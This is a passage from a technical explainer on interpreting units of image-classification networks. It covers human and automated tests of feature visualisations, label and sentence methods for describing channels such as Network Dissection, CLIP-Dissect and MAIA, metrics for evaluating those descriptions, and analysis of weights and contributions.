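Zimmermann and colleagues considered this kind of problem. The activations of the units they checked had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they inferred that the easier and harder photographs should reflect the same behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the activations of 3b:379 also taper off smoothly, yet its images change from clear curves to imperfect curves and then to images without curves. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due partly to participants' misunderstandings and partly to weak responses that follow no simple rule, and in both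 cases the strongest images are a poor guide to the rest of the range.

### Solving the test by elimination

The two-photograph test also has a flaw, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If all the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects.

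To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

Measuring from the new baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. In the 2023 study, participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but ResNet-50's score is about 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's is 26 or 27 points above its own. Small differences between networks in that study therefore mean little.

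Elimination could also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. When the strong images were synthetic, the weak ones were too, and corn is probably harder to recognise in a synthetic image. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage, because photographs still had an advantage when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong image and no weak ones.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that didn't require participants to choose between two options. In one, participants described a feature in their own words. In the other, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Before answering, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph.

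The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. The experimenters ranked the heatmap's pixels and found the percentile p of the clicked pixel, as well as the percentile m at which the heatmap's mean value falls. For a click above the mean, the score is:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If the mean is at the 80th percentile, a click at the 90th scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.75. A click at the mean always scores 0.5, which makes scores comparable between features with small active regions and features with large ones.

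The main study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features it tested were directions learned by sparse autoencoders, so the scores do not apply to single channels. A transformer trained to classify labelled images had the highest median score in the clicking test, 86 out of 100. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Across the six models, the score did not correlate significantly with ImageNet accuracy.

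Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking test. Analysts should therefore test an interpretation on new images even when they find the pictures convincing.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions tended to score higher. This seems plausible, but the comparison included only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units earlier, in 2023, and found no reliable one.

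### Replacing the participants

Human tests are expensive. The 2023 study cost around $12,000, mostly in payments to participants, and its authors estimated that testing every unit of InceptionV1 the same way would cost about $25,000. A program that compares images could replace the participants if it makes similar choices.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried to predict people's choices with LPIPS, which estimates how similar two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a trained network. For each trial of the 2023 study, their program took the reference images that strongly activate the unit, found the one most similar to each new photograph, and chose the photograph with the closer match. For early layers of ResNet-50, its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71, where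 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, where images that activate the same unit may look less alike.

They also proposed a simpler score that needs no trials. It is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. A unit whose top five images all show similar stripes would score high, and one whose top images show a cat, a car and a bridge would score low.

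A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel got much closer to human results in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses DreamSim, a similarity measure adjusted to fit human judgements. For each new photograph q, it computes:

D(q) = mean similarity of q to the strong images − mean similarity of q to the weak images

It then converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

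probability = σ(α × (D(strong photograph) − D(weak photograph)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant α determines how quickly the probability rises with the difference. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The values of D are 0.3 and −0.1, so their difference is 0.4. If α is 5, the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

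The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had rated, and fitted nothing else to those ratings. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores across individual units, and 0.98 across the averages of whole networks. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect program would reach only about 0.82 on individual units.

As a stronger check, the researchers predicted results before collecting them. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, using only units that people had not yet rated, and then tested 236 new participants. People did best on the units that the program had rated easiest, worst on those it had rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

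The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. Human scores based on photographs had shown no such trend in 2023, but they covered only nine networks. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored barely above chance.

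The average score of a ResNet-50 followed a similar pattern during training. It rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, then declined while the network became more accurate. The researchers suggested that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Even before training, the average was above chance, apparently because many untrained units depended strongly on colour. A high score therefore doesn't imply that a unit has learned anything useful.

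The program also has the flaw that Colin and colleagues found. Suppose that the strong images are uninformative, so that both new photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to them. If the weak photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the weak images and the strong photograph only 0.3, D is −0.2 for the weak photograph and 0.1 for the strong one. With α at 5, the program still chooses correctly with a probability of about 0.82.

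The program measures how easily someone could match the images by appearance, so it cannot distinguish a curve detector from a clock detector if both have clocks as their top images. It is useful for finding units to examine more closely or for comparing thousands of units, but the analyst still has to find out what each unit detects.

### Do visualisations activate the same channels as photographs?

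If a visualisation shows what a unit detects in photographs, it should activate many of the same upstream channels as those photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the output units because each one is trained to detect a known class. For example, the visualisation of the cat unit should activate the network in much the same way as photographs of cats.

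For each layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations that two images produce. They used rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations and not on their size. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs with visualisations of their class. They then rescaled the results:

score = (visualisation − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

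Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.4 between a cat photograph and the cat visualisation. The score is then (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a pizza photograph does.

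The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images, because it processes the two along largely different paths.

Even a good visualisation may score below 1. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which makes their activations more alike. A good visualisation might leave out the sky because the aeroplane unit doesn't depend on it, and would score lower as a result. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that visualisations and photographs may differ in the simplest features, such as colours and edges. But neither difference easily explains a score near 0 in the middle layers, where one would expect visualisations and photographs to share at least some shapes and object parts.

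The result is more worrying for output units than for early channels. An output unit of InceptionV1 comes after all the other layers, so the search for a visualisation can activate it in many ways. A channel in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it. Geirhos and colleagues did not run the check on hidden channels, but for 3b:379 one could compare how the layers up to mixed3a respond to its visualisation and to photographs of suitable curves. Until someone does, the best evidence that the visualisation is accurate is that photographs and drawn curves led to the same conclusion.

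Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on natural images essentially unchanged.

### What a maximum leaves open

Their other argument is mathematical and applies to any method that looks for the images with the most extreme activations. Suppose a perfect visualisation method finds the images that activate a unit most and least, and gives both activations. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict the unit's response to any other image from this information.

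Let x be the fraction of a complete arc that an image contains, from 0 to 1, and consider two possible channels:

f(x) = x⁹

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁹

Channels f and g both give 0 when there is no arc and 1 when the arc is complete, and both rise steadily in between. Their visualisations show only these two extremes, so they would be identical. But for half an arc, f gives about 0.002 and g gives about 0.998. Channel f responds only to nearly complete arcs, while g responds strongly to quite small parts of one.

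A person who knows only the extremes could always predict the midpoint, here 0.5, and would never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no other rule for predicting from the extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every function and every such rule, there is another function of the same type with the same extremes for which the rule's worst error is at least half the range. A second theorem is that no rule based on the extremes can always tell correctly even whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

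These results hold for neural networks in general, for those trained in the usual way, and for functions known never to decrease, such as f and g. Guarantees are possible under much stronger assumptions, such as the function being a straight line with a single input. An image classifier has many thousands of inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, and its units are not straight-line functions of them.

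However, the theorem only rules out guarantees, so pictures may still predict the behaviour of particular units. The existence of a function with the same extremes but different behaviour doesn't show that training is likely to produce it. An analyst can also measure the response between the extremes, which the theorem assumes is unknown. The researchers did this for 3b:379 by drawing curves of many orientations and radii and recording its responses. A single drawing of half an arc would distinguish f from g.

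Defenders of visualisation can also point out that its developers never meant it to be used alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that visualisation would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful, and recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples, but add that dataset examples can be manipulated too, so even this combination may not be reliable.

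Only one human test has directly compared a mixture of photographs and synthetic images with photographs alone. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph about as well as those who saw nine photographs. But they typically spent only a few seconds on each trial, and could not draw a new stimulus or trace an activation back to its source. The researchers who studied 3b:379 did both, over several months.

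## Putting a channel into words

Someone who has studied a channel's pictures still has to say what it detects. Confirming that "curve detector" was the right description of 3b:379 took months. Doing the same for thousands of channels is impractical, so since 2017 researchers have written programs that describe channels. Early programs picked a label from a fixed list, and later ones composed formulas or sentences. Anyone can check a description on new images, because the channel should activate on images that fit it and not on others.

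### Matching channels with labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in an image, and looked for the kind it outlined best. To get images in which people had already outlined things, they merged five collections into a dataset named Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

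The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between neighbouring positions, and mark each pixel that reaches the threshold as active.
4. Compare the active pixels with the pixels of each concept, adding up the counts over the whole dataset.

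The score for each concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels that are active and show the concept / pixels that are active or show the concept

Suppose a channel has 400 active pixels, 1,000 pixels show cats, and 200 pixels are in both groups. The union contains 400 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 200 / 1,200, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low. In the example, 54 shared pixels would be enough, so 346 of the 400 active pixels could show something other than a cat. Bau and colleagues found that a different threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

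Fixing the active share at 0.5% also keeps the IoU low for common concepts. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, even if every active pixel shows the concept.

### How many channels matched a concept

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, in a version trained to classify scenes. They started with channels for which people had written a description that other raters accepted. New raters then saw 15 image patches that strongly activated each channel, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases were the human descriptions and others were Network Dissection's labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, broke down the channels by type:

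| Layer | Channels with an accepted description | Most common types | Human descriptions that fitted | Automatic labels that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 colour, 19 texture | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 53 texture, 45 colour | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 109 object, 64 texture | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 127 object, 72 texture | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 114 object, 23 texture | 91% | 71% |

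The automatic labels were best in the last layer, where many channels detect objects that Broden includes. In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures gave good labels for only a minority of the channels.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how many different concepts the channels in each network's last convolutional layer matched. ResNet-152 matched the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. Random mixtures of AlexNet's channels matched far fewer concepts than the channels themselves.

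These counts favour wide layers, because each additional channel is another chance to match a concept. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, compared with AlexNet's 256. VGG-16 had the highest count relative to its number of channels. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels produced many more matches, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 made little difference.

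The matches also depended on what a network had to learn. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet version of AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and for a time its best label was "white".

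### Replacing the human labels

Outlining objects by hand is slow, so *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a segmentation network to label every pixel automatically. The updated method works on unlabelled images, but only with concepts the segmentation network has learned. It compares each channel with 1,825 concepts and treats the channel as active at the 1% of positions where its activation is highest.

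In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 channels matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

The segmentation network's average IoU was only 23% for objects and 29% for parts, so a low score for a channel may partly reflect errors in the reference labels. Channel 150, for example, had an IoU of just 9% for aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet photographs, where a cut-off on its highest activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier's training labels had included airfields and runways, but not aeroplanes.

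### When the right label is missing

Channel 3b:372 of InceptionV1 seems to detect whiskers that point left, but Network Dissection labelled it a cat detector. The mistake is understandable, since the whiskers usually belong to cats, but someone who relied on the label would expect the channel to respond to a cat seen from behind. The labels came from the Broden dataset and couldn't distinguish directions, because Bau and colleagues removed words such as "left" and "top" when they merged the collections that make up the dataset.

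Other channels in mixed3b have similar problems. Their dataset examples suggest they detect curves or boundaries, but Network Dissection matched them weakly with other concepts, often whole objects that such an early layer probably can't recognise. Bau and colleagues had warned that a channel would score poorly if Broden lacked its concept. As 3b:372 shows, a related concept can also take the missing one's place and make the wrong label look reasonable.

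A single label can be incomplete too. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, channel 759 of mixed4e matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.144, well above the cut-off. The images that activated it most strongly showed white ellipsoids as well as jets.

### Combining labels into formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. In the earlier example, 200 of the channel's 400 active pixels showed cats. Suppose another 150 show cars, and cars cover 500 pixels across the dataset, none of which show cats. The formula "cat OR car" then shares 350 pixels with the channel, and the union is 400 + 1,500 − 350 = 1,550 pixels. The IoU rises from 0.17 for "cat" alone to 0.23.

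There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten, then repeatedly extends these with further concepts, keeping the ten best results each time. This can miss the best formula if shorter versions of it score badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that is certain to find the best one.

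In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because allowing more formulas can't lower the best score. But some formulas were clearly more informative than the single labels. For channel 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, so the channel seems to detect sports grounds more generally.

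An OR in a formula doesn't necessarily mean the channel is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas examined 128 channels by hand and judged that 88 detected a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula seemed unrelated even though the images had something in common. For example, the channel with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

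These formulas cover only a channel's strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided the activation range into groups and found a formula for each in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). A channel can therefore have one description for its strong responses and others for weaker ones. Compositional explanations still need images in which the concepts have been outlined, as *CoSy* (2024) points out.

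### Writing sentences

Sentences can describe things for which a fixed list has no label. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that learns from human examples to write such sentences. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks and found the 15 images that activated each unit most. Three people per unit then described what the active regions of those images had in common, which produced about 60,000 descriptions.

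From these, the researchers trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to give description d for a set of images, and another to estimate how common d is for any unit. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = log p(d | images) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose that "animals" has a probability of 0.3 for a unit's images and 0.2 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores about −0.88 and "grass near animals" scores about 0. MILAN therefore chooses the more specific phrase, even though people are slightly less likely to use it for these images.

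On networks left out of its training, MILAN agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection did. It scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. But the people, like MILAN, had seen only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly, so the comparison gives little evidence about weaker activations. MILAN also made mistakes with unfamiliar things, describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and a unit that responded to sea life only as "similar color patterns".

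An analyst can search sentences that describe channels. Hernandez and colleagues searched for words such as "face" and "eyes" to find out whether blurring the faces in ImageNet stops networks from learning to detect faces. They found 142 face-selective units in networks trained on the blurred images, compared with 213 in networks trained on the originals.

### Matching channels with any list of words

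*CLIP-Dissect* needs neither outlined images nor human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network converts images into lists of numbers and the other does the same for text, so that an image and a suitable caption get similar lists. The method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to calculate how well each word fits each image.
2. Record the channel's mean activation for each image.
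3. Choose the word whose fit across the images best matches the activations.

The usual vocabulary is the 20,000 most common English words, but any word list can be used. The similarity measure in the third step matters a great deal. Cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activated the channel. The method therefore relies mainly on images that strongly activate the channel, and it penalises words that fit most images.

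CLIP-Dissect chose the exact label for 58% of the output units of a scene classifier, where the correct labels are known, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Both used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used the pixel labels. Hidden units are harder to check. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match. CLIP-Dissect described every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

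Its labels are sometimes too high-level. CLIP compares a word with the whole image, not just the part that activates the channel, so it could easily score "clock" higher than "curve" for 3b:379.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a model such as CLIP to give every component of a network a position in the same space as images and text. An analyst can then search for components related to a concept, describe them, and compare them.

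### Agents that run experiments

Each of these programs describes a channel from a fixed set of images, without testing the description on new ones. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent meant to automate more of what a human analyst does. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for finding strongly activating photographs and for generating and editing images. According to MIT CSAIL's page for the paper, it forms a hypothesis, tests it, and revises it until it can answer the user's question.

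With 3b:379, for example, such an agent might start by hypothesizing that the channel detects clocks. It could then generate images of a square clock and a round plate. If only the plate activated the channel, the agent would have evidence that the channel detects curves rather than clocks.

Experiments cost more than a single pass over existing images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, spent about $65 on using MAIA to describe 100 units of a ResNet-50, including repeat runs for about ten units that got no description the first time. *AnyBottle* (2026) treats MAIA as impractical for thousands of learned directions, but affordable once an earlier step has reduced them to a handful.

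### Testing a description on all images

Researchers have usually evaluated descriptions by showing people the images that most strongly activate a unit and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. It ignores precision, the share of images fitting the description that strongly activate the unit.

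Six images illustrate the problem: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a channel that responds to pets, the label "pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too general, and the same precision as "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. IoU, counted here in images instead of pixels, is highest for "pet".

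A fuller test uses the description to predict the unit's activation for every image in a large set. Give each image a mark of 1 if it fits the description and 0 if it doesn't, then calculate the correlation between marks and activations:

correlation = mean of (activation − mean activation) × (mark − mean mark) / (s × t)

Here s and t are the standard deviations of the activations and the marks. A correlation of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, up to a change of scale, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

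Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores with two sanity checks. They began with the correct or best available concept for each unit. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the concept's positive marks at random, which makes the description too specific. In the extra-labels test, they added about as many false positive marks as real ones, which makes it too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

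| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of active images that fit | Fails with extra labels |
| Precision | Share of fitting images that are active | Fails with missing labels |
| Accuracy | Share of all images predicted correctly | Fails both |
| AUC | How often an active image ranks above an inactive one | Fails with extra labels |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation of fitting images minus that of the rest | Fails with missing labels |
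| F1 | Precision and recall combined | Passes |
| IoU | Overlap of fitting and active images | Passes |
| AUPRC | Precision across all levels of recall | Passes |
| Correlation | Linear relationship between marks and activations | Passes |

Cosine similarity also passed, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Passing doesn't prove that a score is reliable, so the researchers also tested the scores on units with known concepts, such as output units. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

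Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose that 50 out of 50,000 images activate a unit, and a description fits exactly those 50. If 50 other images are wrongly marked as fitting, precision falls from 1 to 0.5 because half of the marked images are wrong, but accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.9%.

### Samples that flatter a description

Labelling every image is expensive, so many evaluations use the images that activate a unit most strongly and a similar number of random ones. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails the extra-labels test on this kind of sample.

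To see why, take 1,000 images, of which 100 show animals, including ten that show dogs. A dog detector is active for the ten dogs. For the description "animal", recall is 1 and precision is 0.1, so F1 is about 0.18. Evaluating the same description on the ten dogs and ten random images without dogs raises precision to about 0.91 and F1 to about 0.95, although the description is no better, because on average only about one of the random images shows an animal.

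*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses this kind of evaluation, for features of a model that takes both images and text. A program writes a sentence describing each feature from up to five of its strongest samples, then calculates F1 on other positive samples and random negatives. Testing on separate samples is good practice, but the F1 scores may still favour descriptions that are too general.

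Generated images have the opposite weakness. Suppose a channel detects all cars and a program describes it as detecting red sports cars. Images generated from that description will activate the channel, and random comparison images mostly won't, so the description will score well even though it leaves out most of the cars the channel detects. Oikarinen and colleagues list MAIA's original evaluation among those that used generated images and a score similar to mean activation difference.

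The same limitation applies to tests of descriptions of real neurons. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) generated images from descriptions of neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. The images drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. This is strong evidence that the descriptions name things that activate the neurons, but it doesn't show that they name everything that does.

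### How good the descriptions are

In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation to compare the main methods. They estimated that labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample wouldn't work for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, about 91% of random samples of 90 images will not contain it.

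They therefore chose informative images more often and gave them less weight in the calculation, so that the estimate still applied to the whole set. They selected these images using the activations and the predictions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Raters made mistakes on about 13% of images, so the researchers also combined the ratings with SigLIP's predictions. With 90 images per description and two raters per image, the cost fell to $0.72.

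The study covered late layers of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It first evaluated methods automatically, using SigLIP in place of people, and then tested the best ones with people on 100 units per network. Every method in the table gives one description per unit. Linear Explanations, a 2024 method, normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it was limited to one concept.

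| Method | Automatic, ResNet-50 | Automatic, transformer | Human test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | not tested |

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method in the human test designed to explain the whole range of activations. Programs based on language models tended to write overly specific descriptions of the images that activated a unit most strongly, and the quality of the descriptions varied more from unit to unit.

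The comparison has some biases. Linear Explanations chose its concepts with SigLIP, which was also the judge in the automatic evaluation. But Linear Explanations still came first in the human test when the researchers left SigLIP out of the combined ratings. Most methods also generated their descriptions from the same ImageNet images used for scoring, although *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends separate sets. The research group that ran the study also developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because Broden lacks many of the animal species that late ImageNet layers distinguish. The method might do better on earlier layers. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its result may not reflect what newer agents can do.

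Even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.24 means that a linear prediction explains about 6% of the variation, since that share is the square of the correlation.

Descriptions that combine more concepts score higher. When Linear Explanations chose from ImageNet's class labels, its automatic score for the ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4. For the transformer, the version that used SigLIP rose from 0.30 with one concept to 0.35 with an average of 1.8. The longer descriptions are harder to understand and more expensive to check, because raters have to label the images for each concept. Even the highest of these scores corresponds to only about 12% of the variation.

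## Tracing how a channel is computed and used

Pictures and descriptions of a channel both come from comparing its activations with images. The weights are a separate source of evidence, because they determine how earlier channels produce those activations and how later channels use them. If 3b:379 detects curves, its weights should combine smaller pieces of a curve, and the later channels that depend on it most should detect things with curved parts.

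### Reading the weights into a channel

A filter has a separate grid of weights for every upstream channel. If the filter is five positions wide and five high, each grid has 25 entries, one for each position under the filter. A positive entry means that the upstream channel excites the downstream one, or raises its activation, when it is active at that position. A negative entry means that it inhibits it. These are invented grids for a car detector with a three-by-three filter:

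```
from a window detector    from a wheel detector
  2   3   2                -1  -1  -1
  0   1   0                 0   0   0
 -1  -1  -1                 2   3   2
```

Windows above wheels activate this channel strongly, while wheels above windows inhibit it.

An analyst cannot interpret the grids without knowing what each upstream channel detects. In the first layer, the inputs are red, green and blue, so the analyst can display the weights as a small picture. For later layers, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) places a feature visualisation beside each grid to label the upstream channel. If the analyst is wrong about what an upstream channel detects, their account of every channel built from it will also be wrong.

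Channel 3b:379 has a grid for each of the 256 channels in mixed3a, or 6,400 weights in total, so analysts start with the largest grids. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* ranks them by their L2 norm:

size of a grid = √(sum of its squared weights)

A grid that contains 3, −4 and otherwise zeros has a size of 5. Adding the weights would give −1, making a strong pattern of excitation and inhibition look weak. For each channel, the article shows the 50 upstream and 50 downstream channels with the strongest connections, so readers can check whether it discusses only the convenient ones.

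Some channels follow a simple rule. One channel in mixed3a detects the absence of colour, and almost all its large weights are negative and connect it to colour detectors. Upstream activations are never negative, so these weights can only lower the channel's activation. The channel roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

### Multiplying out a bottleneck

The weights that connect 3b:379 to mixed3a don't exist as a single set in the network. Its branch first reduces the 256 channels to a much smaller number, called a bottleneck, and then applies the five-by-five filters. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic because so much information passes through so few of them. Analysts therefore usually skip them and multiply the two sets of weights:

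expanded weight from channel i at position p = the sum, over all bottleneck channels j, of (weight from i to j) × (weight from j at p)

Suppose channel A has weights of 0.5 and −1 to two bottleneck channels, whose own weights to a downstream channel are 4 and 1 at some position. The expanded weight at that position is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so an activation of 10 in channel A should add 10 to the downstream channel.

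This calculation ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. If channel A is the only active channel and there are no biases, the bottleneck channels receive 5 and −10, and the ReLU turns −10 into 0. The real effect is 4 × 5 = 20, twice the prediction. The prediction is correct only if other channels keep the second bottleneck channel above zero throughout.

Analysts can expand weights across more layers in the same way. To do this, Voss and colleagues replace each non-linear step in the network with the closest linear one, then compute gradients through the result. Channel 3b:208, for example, combines several of mixed3a's detectors for the absence of colour. Expanding its weights back to conv2d2 showed that these detectors together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

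For other channels, the expanded weights are misleading. Channel 3b:345 detects object boundaries, partly by combining mixed3a channels that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Let x be how much finer the texture is on the left than on the right. In a simplified version, one upstream channel computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the boundary detector adds them. It responds equally to x = 5 and x = −5, but the expanded weights, 1 and −1, add up to 0. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation between 3b:345 and conv2d2:89, a channel that strongly influences the detectors in between.

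### Contributions on a particular image

A large weight has no effect on an image in which the upstream channel is inactive. To find out what produced a particular response, the analyst calculates each upstream channel's contribution:

contribution of channel i = the sum, over all positions under the filter, of activation of i × weight from i

The following invented example has three upstream channels, each active at one position:

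| Upstream channel | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve detector, similar orientation | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Line detector | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Early curve detector, opposite orientation | 10 | −0.8 | −8 |

With a bias of −12, the total is 30 + 10 − 8 − 12 = 20. The opposite curve detector has the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution.

The value before the ReLU is a sum in which each term other than the bias belongs to one upstream channel, so the contributions and the bias add up to it exactly. But removing a channel doesn't always change the output by the amount that channel contributes. Without the similar curve detector, which contributes 30, the total would be −10. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the output would fall by only 20.

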